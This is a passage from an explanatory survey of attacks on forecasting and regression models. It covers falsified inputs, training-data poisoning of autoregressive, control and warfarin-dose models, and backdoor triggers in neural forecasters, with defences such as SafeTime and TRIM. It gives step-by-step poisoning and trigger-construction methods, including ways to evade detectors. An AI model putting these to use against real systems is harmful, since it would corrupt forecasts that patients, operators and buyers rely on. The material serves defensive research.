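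The printed weights do not match the stated aim of this test. The attackers are supposed to care most about the days with spikes or dips, which are the fifth and tenth. The paper numbers the forecasts from 0, so these are days 4 and 9, but it gives the weight 1 to days 0 and 9 and 0.1 to the rest. This may only be a misprint. If the experiment used these weights, the attackers cared ten times as much about keeping the first day at zero as about the spike or dip on the fifth, which would be another reason for the missed dip. The paper's explanation of W has a similar slip. It uses a weight of √2 to make Friday count twice as much as the other days, but the formula as defined would need a weight of 2.

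A final test on the gas model used 1,000 targets and varied the per-step budget. The greedy attack was close to optimal even with a generous budget, and the gap closed as the budget shrank. This is expected mathematically, because when the changes are tiny, the term ½δᵀQδ is negligible. The best attack then moves each value as far as the budget allows in whichever direction helps. A greedy attacker finds the same answer, so exact optimisation adds little when the budget is tight.

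### Choosing which day to verify

A year later, Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2017) studied how the forecaster can defend against such attacks in *Explicit Defense Actions Against Test-Set Attacks*. The forecaster can verify one past value, which prevents the attacker from falsifying it, but must choose that value without knowing what the attacker wants. The attacker knows the model and which value the forecaster will verify. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds.

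The 2017 paper proves that the worst possible attacker does exactly as much damage as one who tries to push the forecast as far as possible from what it would have been without an attack. The forecaster can therefore prepare for the second kind of attacker alone, instead of planning for every possible target, which would be hard.

Because the model is linear, falsifying the inputs by δ moves the forecasts by Mδ, whatever the honest values were. If the attacker's budget limits the length of δ to c, the worst attack points in the direction that M stretches most. This direction is the right singular vector belonging to M's largest singular value, σ, and the squared change in the forecasts is c²σ². To choose a day, the forecaster:

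1. sets the column of M for one day to zero, since the attacker can no longer change that value
2. computes the largest singular value of what remains
3. repeats this for every day, and verifies the one that leaves the smallest value.

The paper's example uses Wednesday's and Thursday's stock prices to forecast Friday's and Saturday's, with the weights 1.5 and −1. Adding 1 to Wednesday's price changes the two forecasts by −1 and −1.5, and adding 1 to Thursday's changes them by 1.5 and 1.25. With c = 1, the worst attacks are:

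| Day verified | Worst attack | Squared change in the forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| None | Wednesday −0.68, Thursday +0.74 | 6.92 |
| Wednesday | Thursday +1 | 3.81 |
| Thursday | Wednesday +1 | 3.25 |

The forecaster should verify Thursday's value because this removes more than half of the possible damage, partly by preventing the attacker from combining changes to the two days.

Alfeld, Zhu and Barford applied the method to ten futures markets, including gold, silver and the Russian rouble, with models of order 5 that forecast seven days. Verifying the best day cut the worst-case loss by between 78% (the rouble) and more than 97% (silver). The loss is squared, so the forecasts' largest possible deviation fell by roughly 53% to 83%. These calculations assume the worst possible attacker and infallible verification.

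In all ten markets, the best day to verify was the most recent one, which also had the largest weight. Neither pattern is reliable in general. Across 10,000 random stationary models, the day with the largest weight was the best choice only about 55% of the time, and the most recent day about 49%. In 24% of the models, neither day was best. Market prices are probably an easy case, because tomorrow's price is usually close to today's and older prices add little.

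The analysis also covers only a single forecast. If a forecaster makes a new forecast every day and always verifies the latest value, then after five days they will have verified all the values that a model of order 5 uses.

### Attackers who cannot wait for all the data

The attacker in the 2016 paper sees all the past values before changing any of them. This is realistic for a company that misreports old figures, but not for the hacker in the per-step budget example, who cannot send fake visits to a website on days that have already passed. Alfeld and colleagues acknowledged that many attackers have to act day by day, and that such attackers can never do better than one who sees all the values first.

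Chen and Zhu (2019), in *State Attack on Autoregressive Models*, worked out the day-by-day attack, which they published the following year as *Optimal Attack against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment* (2020). Their attacker changes the world and not just the record of it. On each day t, the attacker gives the series a push u(t) before knowing that day's random noise. The push changes the next value, which then influences all later values as well as the forecasts. The attacker minimises the expected total of

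(forecast − target)², summed over the forecasts that matter, plus λu(t)², summed over the days.

If the series evolves linearly, this is a standard problem in control theory, the linear quadratic regulator. The method is to work backwards from the end. In one of Chen and Zhu's experiments, the series follows x(t+1) = 1 + 0.5x(t) + u(t) plus noise, while the forecaster uses a slightly inaccurate model, 0.9 + 0.6x. The attacker wants every forecast for the next day to be 1, and λ is 0.09. For the last push that matters, the attacker minimises

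(0.5 + 0.3x + 0.6u)² + 0.09u²

where the first bracket is the gap between the next forecast and the target. The minimum is at u = −(0.667 + 0.4x). If x is 1, for example, the attacker pushes the series down by 1.07, and the expected forecast falls from 1.8 to 1.16. Apart from a constant due to the noise, the cost of this final stage is 0.2(0.5 + 0.3x)².

One day earlier, the attacker adds this future cost to the immediate one and minimises the sum. The minimum is again a quadratic function of x, so the attacker can repeat this step back to the first day. This gives a rule for each day that determines the push from the current state of the series. Higher-order models use the same procedure with matrices instead of single numbers.

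This attack cut the attacker's total loss from 7.99 without an attack to 0.64. When the attacker instead tried to steer each day's forecast for day 10, the loss fell only from 12.82 to 8.95. Distant forecasts are hard to steer because the forecaster multiplies the latest value by 0.6 for each day ahead, so only about 1% of a change to that value remains in a forecast nine days ahead.

### When greed is worse than doing nothing

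Planning ahead can make an attack much more effective. In another experiment, Chen and Zhu used a series of order 3 that swings around zero, and the attacker wanted the forecasts to swing half as widely. They compared the optimal attack with a greedy one, which chooses each push to improve only the next day's forecasts. The attacker's average loss over 50 trials was 133.9 without an attack, 11.5 with the optimal attack and 1,492 with the greedy one.

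The greedy attacker fails because of the forecaster's weights, which are 0.41 for the latest value, −0.29 for the one before and −0.68 for the one before that. A push has a modest effect on the next forecast but a larger, opposite effect two days later, when the greedy attacker has to push harder in the same direction to cancel it. Putting Chen and Zhu's numbers into the greedy rule shows that the series eventually stops swinging and keeps moving in one direction, growing by about 22% a day. The optimal attacker accounts for the delayed effect from the start.

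If the series evolves nonlinearly, the attacker can use model predictive control, which means planning several days ahead, carrying out only the first push, observing the result and planning again. To make each plan, the attacker approximates the dynamics as linear, solves the resulting problem and repeats these steps until the plan stops improving. In Chen and Zhu's test, the attacker's objective (lower is better) was 2.129 without an attack, 0.607 with planning and 0.615 with the greedy rule. Planning barely improved on the greedy rule, probably because the forecaster used only the latest value, so a value the attacker had pushed could not receive a larger weight in a later forecast.

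These attackers know exactly how the series evolves, which is a stronger assumption than knowing the forecaster's weights. The 2020 version also covers attackers who have to estimate the models from data before planning the attack.

### The same ideas in neural forecasters

Most neural network forecasters also take a window of recent values as input, so they face the same kind of attack. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, point out that many attacks on these forecasters could not be carried out, because they compute the changes for each window separately even though successive windows overlap. The value for the same Tuesday might have to be raised in one window and lowered in the next. A day-by-day attacker like Chen and Zhu's avoids this problem because it changes each day's value only once.

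Su and colleagues instead compute a single change for each moment by adding up the gradients from every window that contains it. They tested four neural forecasters on data from electricity transformers and allowed each value to change by up to 10%. Their attack raised the mean squared error by 10.9% on average, compared with at most 6.4% for eight earlier methods. The earlier methods were at a disadvantage because they produced conflicting changes for the same moment, and one had to be picked at random. Even a 10.9% increase is modest for an attacker who can alter every input.

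Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, studied Spacetime, a neural forecaster that carries a summary of the past from step to step. When its nonlinear layers pass their inputs through unchanged, the network reduces to one matrix, and the worst small change to its inputs is the right singular vector for the largest singular value, as in the 2017 defence paper. Anand and Pappas also show that if the part of the model that generates forecasts is unstable, the damage can grow exponentially with the length of the forecast. In a stationary autoregressive model, by contrast, the effect of a falsified value eventually dies away.

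As a defence, Anand and Pappas retrained the network on attacked inputs with the correct answers. The benefit was small on traffic data, where the average error under attack fell by about 5%. On river flow data, the error under attack fell from 12.06 to 10.10, but the error without an attack fell even more, from 10.62 to 7.35, so any benefit from the defence is hard to separate from the model's general gain in accuracy. The attack added 2.75 to the retrained model's error, compared with 1.44 before retraining.

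## Corrupting a time series before the forecaster learns from it

Corrupting the series that a forecaster trains on changes its weights, so the damage lasts until the next retraining. An attacker who instead falsifies the inputs of a fixed forecaster has to do so again for every new forecast. In 2019, Alfeld and colleagues showed how to compute the training attack for linear autoregressive models. In their example, Alice is selling her company to Bob, who will fit a model to its past quarterly profits to forecast future ones. By rescheduling sales or large purchases, sometimes legally, Alice can lead Bob to learn a model that forecasts high profits.

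### One value in several training examples

Suppose Bob has the series a, b, c, d, e, f and wants to predict each value from the previous two. He first turns the series into a table of training examples, then fits the weights by ordinary least squares:

| Value to predict | One step earlier | Two steps earlier |
|---|---|---|
| f | e | d |
| e | d | c |
| d | c | b |
| c | b | a |

This table is a Hankel matrix, in which every diagonal from lower left to upper right repeats a single value. The table has 12 cells, but Alice controls only six values. Changing c alters one label and two features.

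Earlier attacks on regression could not handle this. Mei and Zhu's attack on the lake ice record changed only the labels, and a 2018 attack on linear regression, described in the next section, changes only the features. Either attack would make the value of c differ between rows, and no series produces such a table.

### A gradient in two parts

Alice's loss A is half the squared distance between Bob's weights θ and the weights she wants him to learn. If v is the series and D is the table, the chain rule gives:

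∇A = (θ − θ_target)ᵀ · ∂θ/∂D · ∂D/∂v

The last factor describes the transformation. For each value in the series, it has a 1 for every cell where that value appears and a 0 for every other cell. The middle factor describes the learner, and is the implicit gradient for least squares. Bob's weights satisfy XᵀXθ = Xᵀy, where X holds the features and y the labels. If the table changes by dX and dy, the weights change by dθ, where

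XᵀX dθ = Xᵀ(dy − dX θ) + dXᵀ(y − Xθ).

An attack on the labels alone would keep only the term Xᵀdy.

The missing terms can reverse the direction of the attack. For example, a model that predicts each value from the one before has two training examples in the series 1, 2, 1. They are (1, 2) and (2, 1), so the weight is (1 × 2 + 2 × 1)/(1² + 2²) = 0.8. Raising the middle value increases the weight at a rate of 0.2 through its role as a label, but decreases it at a rate of 0.44 through its role as a feature. The total is −0.24, and raising the middle value to 2.1 lowers the weight to 0.776, whereas an attacker who considered only the label would expect the weight to rise.

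An attacker who keeps the two factors separate can reuse them. If Bob also adds a column of ones to include a constant in his model, Alice only needs to multiply by one more matrix.

### How far did the attack move the model?

Alfeld and colleagues tested the attack on 100 artificial series of 100 values each, generated by random stationary models of order 7. For each fitted model, they drew 50 target models at each of three distances from it: 1.294, 1.399 and 1.514, the 5th, 25th and 50th percentiles of the distances between the fitted models. The attacker knew the series and the learning algorithm and used projected gradient descent. The budget capped the Euclidean norm of the vector of changes at between 0.25 and 2. Because the noise at each step has a variance of 1, the norm of a series is typically 10 or more, so the smallest budget allows a change of at most about 2.5% of that norm.

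The table gives the attacker's average loss. The first row is calculated from the distances, since the paper does not report the loss without an attack.

| Budget | Target at 1.294 | Target at 1.399 | Target at 1.514 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.837 | 0.979 | 1.146 |
| 0.25 | 0.393 | 0.573 | 0.722 |
| 0.5 | 0.369 | 0.545 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.502 | 0.646 |
| 2 | 0.294 | 0.446 | 0.580 |

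Alfeld and colleagues subtract the loss of 0.393 from the distance of 1.294 and conclude that the smallest budget moved the model by 0.911 on average (the subtraction actually gives 0.901). But the loss is half a squared distance, so it can't be subtracted from a distance. A loss of 0.393 corresponds to a remaining distance of about 0.89, so the model ended about 0.41 closer to the target. On these figures, the smallest budget removed 53% of the loss for the nearest targets and 37% for the farthest.

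They also found it surprising that the loss grows much faster than the distance to the target. At the smallest budget, the farthest targets are 17% farther away than the nearest, but their loss is 84% higher. Squaring explains much of this. If the attack had brought every model 0.41 closer to its target, the loss for the farthest targets would have been about 0.61, which accounts for two-thirds of the increase.

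The effect of the budget is harder to explain. For the nearest targets, the first 0.25 of budget appears to reduce the loss by 0.444, while the next 0.25 reduces it by only 0.024. Least-squares weights change smoothly with the data, so the second 0.25 should have helped nearly as much as the first. The targets may have been closer to the fitted models than the stated distances imply, in which case the smallest budget achieved much less than either calculation suggests.

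### Poisoning a model of a machine

Engineers fit similar models to equipment they want to control. A linear dynamical system follows x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + noise, where x is the system's state, such as a room's temperature, and u is an input, such as the power supplied to a heater. To identify the system, an engineer applies random inputs, records the states and estimates A and B by least squares. Each recorded state is a label at one step and a feature at the next, as in the Hankel matrix.

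Russo (2022), in *Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems*, showed that altering the records has the same effect on the estimate as adding the false noise

Δx(t+1) − AΔx(t) − BΔu(t).

The error grows with this noise and shrinks when the recorded states and inputs are large. An attacker therefore wants to add false noise and make the recorded states and inputs smaller than they really were.

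In one of Russo's examples, the true values are a = 0.7 and b = 0.5. The attacker replaces the recorded inputs with fresh random numbers from the same distribution, so no test of the inputs alone can reveal the change. The false inputs are unrelated to the states, so the estimate of b approaches zero as the data accumulate, and the engineer may conclude that the heater has no effect.

This attack is easy to detect another way. A statistic that measures how much the inputs help explain the states was 0.15 after 1,000 poisoned steps, compared with 233 for clean data. An engineer who knows the heater works would be suspicious. Russo therefore also designed an attack that evades the standard tests, including those that look for patterns in the model's errors.

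The attacker may not need to know the system. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026), the attacker doesn't know the system matrices A and B and alters only the recorded states. The engineer then designs a controller for the wrong system, and that controller makes the real system unstable.

### Backdoors in neural forecasters

Each of these attacks makes the victim's model generally wrong, and the errors may be noticed in ordinary use. A backdoored forecaster produces the attacker's chosen forecast only when its recent inputs contain a trigger. *BACKTIME* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the first backdoor attack on models that forecast many related series together, such as the readings of hundreds of traffic sensors.

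The attacker picks moments in the training data, overwrites four time steps with a trigger and overwrites the next seven, which the model learns to predict, with the target pattern, such as a cone-shaped peak. Lin and colleagues compute the triggers as follows:

1. Train a surrogate forecaster on the clean data, and choose the moments it predicts worst. In a preliminary test, these were the easiest to attack.
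2. Insert triggers produced by a small neural network, followed by the target pattern, and train the surrogate on the result.
3. Hold the surrogate fixed and adjust the trigger network so that the surrogate's forecasts move closer to the target pattern.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

This procedure approximately solves a bilevel program. The gradient in step 3 treats the victim's parameters as fixed when the trigger changes, much as the multi-task attack treated Ω as fixed. The trigger network's input contains only values from before the trigger, because an attacker using the backdoor on live data must insert the trigger before later values are available.

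The table gives average errors for three neural forecasters that each use 12 past steps to predict the next 12. The target error is the gap between the forecast and the attacker's pattern, so a low value means a successful attack. For the clean models, Lin and colleagues measured the target error without a trigger. PEMS03, PEMS04 and PEMS08 are traffic datasets, and ETTm1 is another standard forecasting dataset.

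| Data | Target error, clean | Target error, random triggers | Target error, BackTime | Ordinary error, clean | Ordinary error, BackTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | 35.6 | 22.0 | 17.5 | 17.3 | 18.2 |
| PEMS04 | 46.8 | 30.0 | 26.2 | 24.3 | 22.6 |
| PEMS08 | 40.7 | 34.7 | 21.5 | 19.3 | 19.7 |
| Weather | 94.4 | 23.8 | 15.5 | 12.8 | 8.4 |
| ETTm1 | 2.58 | 1.59 | 1.41 | 1.25 | 1.14 |

The attack worked on all five datasets with little or no loss of ordinary accuracy. But on every dataset except PEMS08, random triggers achieved at least three-quarters of the same improvement, which suggests planting the target pattern matters more than optimising the trigger.

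Lin and colleagues poisoned 3% of the time steps in 30% of the series. The attack changes more data than these percentages suggest because it overwrites 11 steps for each poisoned one, so up to a third of each attacked series is false, or about 10% of all the values. The forecaster trains on overlapping windows of 24 steps, so each 11-step change appears in 34 of them. On average, a training window overlaps about one of these changes.

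Even so, two anomaly detectors trained on clean data could barely find the altered segments. Their AUC was between 0.50 and 0.65.

### Delayed patterns and longer forecasts

BackTime's target pattern begins immediately after the trigger, at the same time in every attacked series. In *Beyond Immediate Activation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed triggers that also set when the pattern begins, with a different delay for each series. They imagine an attacker who wants to worsen a traffic jam. A trigger at about 18:00 makes the model forecast congestion on the side roads half an hour later and on the main road an hour later, so that drivers avoid the detours.

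At the same poisoning rates, the better of the two versions had an average target error of 3.5 on the weather data, compared with 23.2 for BackTime with a separate trigger network trained for each delay. On PEMS03 the errors were 17.2 and 22.0. A much simpler method also did better than BackTime on both datasets, with errors of 7.4 and 18.6. It finds the real segment most similar to the target pattern and uses whatever came before it as the trigger. An anomaly detector again did little better than chance on the traffic data, with an AUC of at most 0.53.

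*BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended the attack from forecasts of 12 steps to forecasts of up to 720. A short trigger has little influence so far ahead, so BadTime divides it among the series that most affect the target series and places each piece at the delay where its influence is strongest. Across 42 combinations of models and datasets, with forecasts of 96 steps, the average target error was 0.29, compared with 0.67 for BackTime and 0.72 for models with no backdoor. In a test with forecasts of 720 steps, the three errors were 0.51, 0.86 and 0.96.

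The comparison is somewhat unfair to BackTime, because the attacker in *BadTime* controls more than the data. The victim has outsourced training to a platform the attacker runs, so the attacker can also change the loss function to give poisoned examples more weight. By default, the attacker poisons 10% of the training examples, although Xiang and colleagues report that 1% is enough.

A victim who receives such a model can try to remove the backdoor by pruning or retraining the model. Xiang and colleagues measured how much of the attack's effect on the target error each method removed. Pruning the least active 90% of channels in the model's last block removed only 12% to 34% of the effect. Retraining on 5% of the original clean data removed 18% to 52%, and retraining on half of the data removed 86% to 95%. A victim with the resources to retrain on that much data would have had less reason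 to outsource the training.

### Finding triggers in spacecraft models

Spacecraft operators regularly retrain their forecasters as conditions change, which gives an attacker repeated opportunities to poison them. The European Space Agency ran a public competition on this problem from May to August 2025, described in *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* (Kotowski, Wilczyński and colleagues, 2025). Competitors had to reconstruct the triggers hidden in 45 neural forecasters without seeing the poisoned data. Each model had its own trigger, 75 steps long and covering up to three channels of spacecraft measurements. When the trigger appeared in the input, the model forecast a copy of it.

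The organisers asked for the trigger's shape because an unusual response alone would not prove an attack. The model may have learned a legitimate sequence, such as a manoeuvre, and an expert needs to see the pattern to tell the difference. The organisers warn that, in the worst case, a backdoor that keeps forecasting the same event could lead to a spacecraft repeatedly entering safe mode.

Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2026) later revealed in *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* how they had planted the triggers. They started from one clean model, trained on 14 years of data, and fine-tuned it separately for each trigger. The poisoned segment was a thirtieth of the dataset but half of the fine-tuning data. They inserted a trigger after every 400 time steps, so the segment held only about 50 to 60 copies.

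The competition attracted 217 teams. The organisers gave them the clean data, the clean model and the length of the triggers, which a real investigator would usually not know. They also supplied a baseline method, which searches for an addition to the input that strongly changes the forecast and makes the forecast follow the input's shape. The baseline could roughly reconstruct some triggers, but only after its settings had been tuned.

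### Searching for the target instead of the trigger

An attacker can make triggers varied and inconspicuous, but the victim still has to learn the target from the training data. Obioma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Betrays the Trigger*, built a defence, SafeTime, on this requirement. Suppose that on three occasions the values planted after a trigger exceed the natural ones by 8, 10 and 12. A forecaster that minimises squared error learns the average, so it will add 10 to its forecast whenever it sees the trigger. In general, if Δ is the planted deviation and X is a history that contains the trigger, then:

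forecast − natural continuation = E[Δ | X]

An attacker can vary the individual patterns, but if the deviations average zero for every triggered history, the model learns no backdoor. The common part of the planted patterns must therefore recur in the training data, where a defender can look for it. BackTime's target patterns are in fact identical in shape. The anomaly detectors had compared the data with normal behaviour, whereas SafeTime looks for repetition:

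1. Find sudden movements that are unusual for the time of day.
2. Compare the shapes around them with shapes at the same time on other days. Flag any series in which a shape recurs more than the daily cycle explains, or which shares one with other series at the same moments.
3. Test the flagged series again after subtracting what the unsuspected series can predict.
4. Replace all the training labels of each flagged series with estimates from the unflagged ones, and leave the histories as they are.

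The triggers remain in the data, but ordinary behaviour now follows them. SafeTime needs no clean data and no knowledge of the attack. In tests on five datasets, it flagged 2,759 of the 2,765 series poisoned by BackTime and the delayed attack, and wrongly flagged 124 unpoisoned series.

The next table gives the percentage of forecasts closer to the attacker's pattern than to the true values, averaged over six types of forecaster. *TimeGuard* (2026) is an earlier defence that selects reliable training data for each series separately.

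| Model | BackTime | Delayed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, no trigger in the input | 15.1 | 35.5 |
| Poisoned, trigger in the input | 79.5 | 54.0 |
| Poisoned, with TimeGuard | 31.1 | 55.1 |
| Poisoned, with SafeTime | 13.8 | 32.0 |
| Trained on clean data, trigger in the input | 23.0 | 48.9 |

SafeTime removed almost all of the effect of both triggers. In the last row, the delayed attack's trigger succeeded 48.9% of the time on models that had never seen poisoned data. Most of its success therefore comes from disturbing the forecaster's inputs at deployment, which casts doubt on whether the attack is a backdoor.

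Obioma and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of SafeTime and the chance to test each poisoned dataset against it. When the attacker varied the planted patterns, inserting the trigger raised the attacks' success rate by 61 to 95 percentage points before the defence and by at most 4 after it. Poisoning different series at different moments hid up to half of them from the detector, but the trigger then added less than 5 points even without a defence. In the one attack that survived, the attacker gave up 95 of 96 electricity series and kept the only one SafeTime had missed, where the trigger still added 56 points.

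The defence can also reduce accuracy, because it replaces the labels of every series it flags. On clean weather data, it flagged 8 of the 21 series and raised the forecasting error by 4.4%. On weather data poisoned by another attack, it tripled one forecaster's ordinary error. It works best when most series are clean and predict the flagged ones well, as neighbouring traffic sensors do. A buyer who has only one company's quarterly profits has no other series to estimate the labels from.

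## Linear regression: an attack, a trimming defence and provable limits

Linear regression predicts a number, such as a drug dose, from a weighted sum of features. The model is simple enough that researchers can compute attacks on it, test defences and prove limits on the damage. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) did all three in *Manipulating Machine Learning*.

### Moving the response as well as the features

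Attacks on classifiers fix the label of each poison point in advance, because a class label cannot change gradually. In regression, the label is a number, called the response, so an attacker can use the implicit gradient to adjust both the response and the features. Jagielski and colleagues started from the 2015 attack on feature selection, which changes only the features, and added versions that change both. They rescale all values to between 0 and 1, and the poison must stay in that range.

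Their analysis suggests that a poison point should keep pushing in the direction in which it has already moved the model. In the earlier least-squares example, a point at x = 1 with the response −1 lowered the slope from 1 to 0.667. Lowering its response to −2 would bring the slope down to 0.5. The best poison therefore tends to end up at the edge of the permitted range, which led to a much faster attack called StatP:

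1. Estimate the mean and covariance of the training data, and draw random points from a normal distribution with those values.
2. Round every feature to 0 or 1.
3. Ask the victim's model for its prediction at each point, and set the response to the opposite end of the range.

StatP needs no gradient and no knowledge of the learning algorithm. It ran in about a tenth of a second on data where the optimised attack took more than five minutes.

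Jagielski and colleagues tested the attacks on models that predict doses of the blood thinner warfarin, loan interest rates and house prices. They used 1,400 records from each dataset and trained on a third of them. Poison made up 4% to 20% of the training data. The optimised attack usually did more damage than StatP, but StatP matched it in two tests of ridge regression and beat it by 11% when LASSO predicted interest rates. The largest increase in mean squared error over a clean model was 156-fold.

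The attack's design made a large difference. These are the errors for LASSO on house prices with 20% poison:

| Starting response | What the attacker moves | Harm measured on | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed (y becomes 1 − y) | Features | Training data | 0.054 |
| Reversed | Features and response | Training data | 0.052 |
| Reversed | Features and response | Validation data | 0.369 |
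| Reversed, then rounded to 0 or 1 | Features | Training data | 0.172 |
| Reversed, then rounded to 0 or 1 | Features and response | Training data | 0.172 |

An error of 0.369 is worse than always predicting 0.5, which could not give an error above 0.25. Jagielski and colleagues attribute much of the attack's success to moving the response, but in this table moving the response alone achieves nothing. The big gain came from measuring harm on separate validation data. The house data have 275 features and only about 470 training records, so a model can fit its training data well and still fail on other houses.

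### What happened to the drug doses

With 20% poison, the optimised attack on LASSO changed the predicted warfarin dose by at least 93% for three-quarters of patients, at least 139% for half, and at least 359% for a tenth. The paper sometimes calls these figures averages, but its table gives them as quantiles. An increase of 139% would raise the median dose of 30 mg a week to about 72 mg. With 8% poison, the predicted dose still changed by at least 75% for half of the patients.

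In most cases, an attacker without the training data could do about as well by computing the poison on similar records. The main exception was ridge regression on house prices, where poison computed on similar records caused less than half as much error as poison computed on the real data.

### TRIM: fit, discard, refit

If the defender knew the right model, poison would be easy to find, because it would lie far from the model's predictions. If the defender knew which points were poison, the right model would be easy to fit. TRIM, the defence that Jagielski and colleagues propose, alternates between the two problems. It needs an estimate of n, the number of honest points:

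1. Choose n points at random and fit the model to them.
2. Compute the residual, the gap between the response and the prediction, for every point in the dataset.
3. Keep the n points with the smallest residuals and refit the model to those.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error on the points kept stops falling.

For example, take four honest points on the line y = x, plus a poison point at (5, 0). The model is y = wx, and the defender knows that one point is poison, so n is 4. The table gives the size of each residual for two different random starts:

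| Point | Start without (1, 1): w = 0.54 | After refitting: w = 1 | Start without (4, 4): w = 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.46 | 0 | 0.64 |
| (2, 2) | 0.93 | 0 | 1.28 |
| (3, 3) | 1.39 | 0 | 1.92 |
| (4, 4) | 1.85 | 0 | 2.56 |
| (5, 0), poison | 2.69 | 5 | 1.79 |

Starting without (1, 1), TRIM discards the poison after one fit and recovers the true slope. If it starts without (4, 4), that point has the largest residual, so TRIM discards it again and stops with the poison still in the data. The other three possible starts all succeed. A defender can therefore run TRIM from several starts and keep the result with the smallest error, which here is 0 instead of about 9.

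In the experiments, TRIM kept the mean squared error at most 1% above the clean model's and took about 0.02 seconds. Older methods did much worse. Huber regression, which reduces the influence of large residuals, had more than three times the error of the undefended ridge model on house prices. RANSAC, which fits models to random samples and looks for one with few outliers, left the error at 4.7 times the clean level.

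These tests favoured TRIM because the defender knew exactly how many points were poison and the attacker computed the poison without taking TRIM into account. Poison at the edge of the permitted range tends to have large residuals, which TRIM uses to detect it.

### What the guarantee covers

Jagielski and colleagues also proved a bound that holds for any poison, including poison designed to defeat TRIM. Let the number of poison points be αn. Among all sets of n points, consider the one that a model can fit with the smallest loss. The honest data are one such set, so the smallest loss is no greater than the clean model's. At most αn of the points in the best set are poison, so at least (1 − α)n are honest. Their total squared error cannot exceed the total for the whole set, and dividing by (1 − α)n instead of n gives:

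error on those honest points ≤ clean model's loss / (1 − α)

α is the ratio of poisoned to honest data, and for α = 0.2 the error is at most 1.25 times the clean loss. In the experiments, 20% poison meant a fifth of the whole training set, so α is 0.25 and the limit is 1.33 times the clean loss.

The bound applies to the best possible set of points, whereas TRIM may stop at a worse set, as the example shows. The bound also doesn't cover the honest points that TRIM discards. Jagielski and colleagues argue that the remaining honest points will resemble the full data if α is small. But an attacker may be able to choose which points TRIM discards. If those points came mostly from patients with an uncommon gene variant, the model could satisfy the bound and still predict dangerous doses for those patients.

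### When the amount of poison is unknown

TRIM needs an estimate of how much of the data is poisoned, which a real defender rarely knows. This is the main criticism of TRIM in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, 2020). If the estimate is too low, poisoned points remain in the data, and if it is too high, TRIM discards clean points that the model needs.

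iTrim runs TRIM repeatedly with increasing estimates of the poisoning rate, such as 0%, 2% and 4%. As the estimate rises, the training error falls sharply until the poison is gone, then levels off. iTrim chooses the first estimate at which the error levels off.

They tested it against their own attack, Flip, which requires only some similar data and the permitted range of responses. The attacker copies the examples whose responses are closest to either end of the range, keeps their features, and moves each response to the opposite end. Unlike StatP, Flip also works against nonlinear models. StatP places its poison in corners with few honest points, so a flexible model can fit both the poison and the honest data. Ten percent StatP poison raised a neural network's mean squared error only from 0.051 to 0.055.

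Across 26 datasets and seven types of regression model, 4% Flip poison roughly doubled the mean squared error of most models. For warfarin, Müller and colleagues used 2% poison, because 59 contributors had assembled the dataset and supplied an average of 1.7% each. The table gives the mean absolute error of the predicted doses:

| Model | Clean | Poisoned | Poisoned, with iTrim |
|---|---|---|---|
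| LASSO | 8.49 | 11.20 | 8.49 |
| Ridge regression | 8.49 | 10.99 | 8.51 |
| Huber regression | 8.40 | 8.46 | 8.41 |
| Neural network | 10.05 | 12.33 | 9.86 |
| Support vector regression | 10.85 | 12.52 | 11.19 |

Without a defence, the number of patients whose predicted dose was within 20% of the correct one typically fell by about a fifth. This is more worrying than the 359% changes, because a single dishonest contributor could supply 2% of the data.

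Huber regression barely needed a defence against Flip, although it had failed against the optimised attack. This is probably because it limits the influence of extreme responses but not of extreme features. Flip leaves the features unchanged, whereas the optimised attack can change both features and responses.

iTrim also did better than TRIM on average over the 26 datasets. But Müller and colleagues had TRIM assume 14% poison when the true figure was at most 10%, so it always discarded too much. And iTrim depends on poison having a much larger training error than honest data. If an attacker chose poison that the final model fitted well, there would be no sharp fall in the error to reveal it.

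### A ceiling on the damage after filtering

A defender can also remove outliers before training and then calculate the most harm that the remaining poison could do. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang showed how to do this for linear classifiers in 2017. Suppose that a filter accepts only points in a fixed region F, and that the poison equals a share ε of the clean data. Training on the clean data and the poison P produces the parameters θ\*. For any other parameters θ:

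clean loss of θ\* ≤ clean loss of θ\* + ε × average loss of θ\* on P ≤ clean loss of θ + ε × largest loss of θ on any point in F

The first step holds because losses are never negative. The second holds because θ\* minimises the middle expression (ignoring any penalty on the weights), so θ cannot give a lower value on the same data, and because no poison point can have a larger loss than the worst point in F. The defender can try any θ, and the lowest result is the tightest upper bound.

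For example, if a model has an average hinge loss of 0.04 on clean data and the worst permitted point has a loss of 3, then 3% poison can raise the clean loss to at most 0.04 + 0.03 × 3 = 0.13. Every misclassified point has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the error rate is at most 13%. If the worst permitted point has a loss of 20, the ceiling is 64%, which is little help. Searching for the lowest ceiling also produces a candidate attack, made up of the worst permitted points. When this attack nearly reaches the ceiling, the ceiling is close to the worst damage an attacker could do.

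The ceiling was low for the digits 1 and 7 and for Dogfish, a set of dog and fish images. It was much higher for IMDB, a set of film reviews that a model classifies as positive or negative. On IMDB, 3% poison raised the test error from 12% to 23% despite the filter.

The number of features helps explain the difference. IMDB has almost 90,000, one for each word. A filter that measures distance from the average review has to allow for ordinary variation in all the word counts. If honest points varied by about 1 unit in each of 10,000 directions, they would typically lie 100 units from the average. An attacker could then move a point 100 units in a single harmful direction without making it unusually distant.

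The calculation also assumes that the training data represent the test data, that the filter removes no important clean points, and that the poison doesn't change the filter itself. The last assumption fails when there is a lot of poison. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) reports that the 2017 attack raised the error on the digits by 39 percentage points when the poison equalled 30% of the clean data, because it shifted the class averages the filter relied on.

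### Poison that passes the filters

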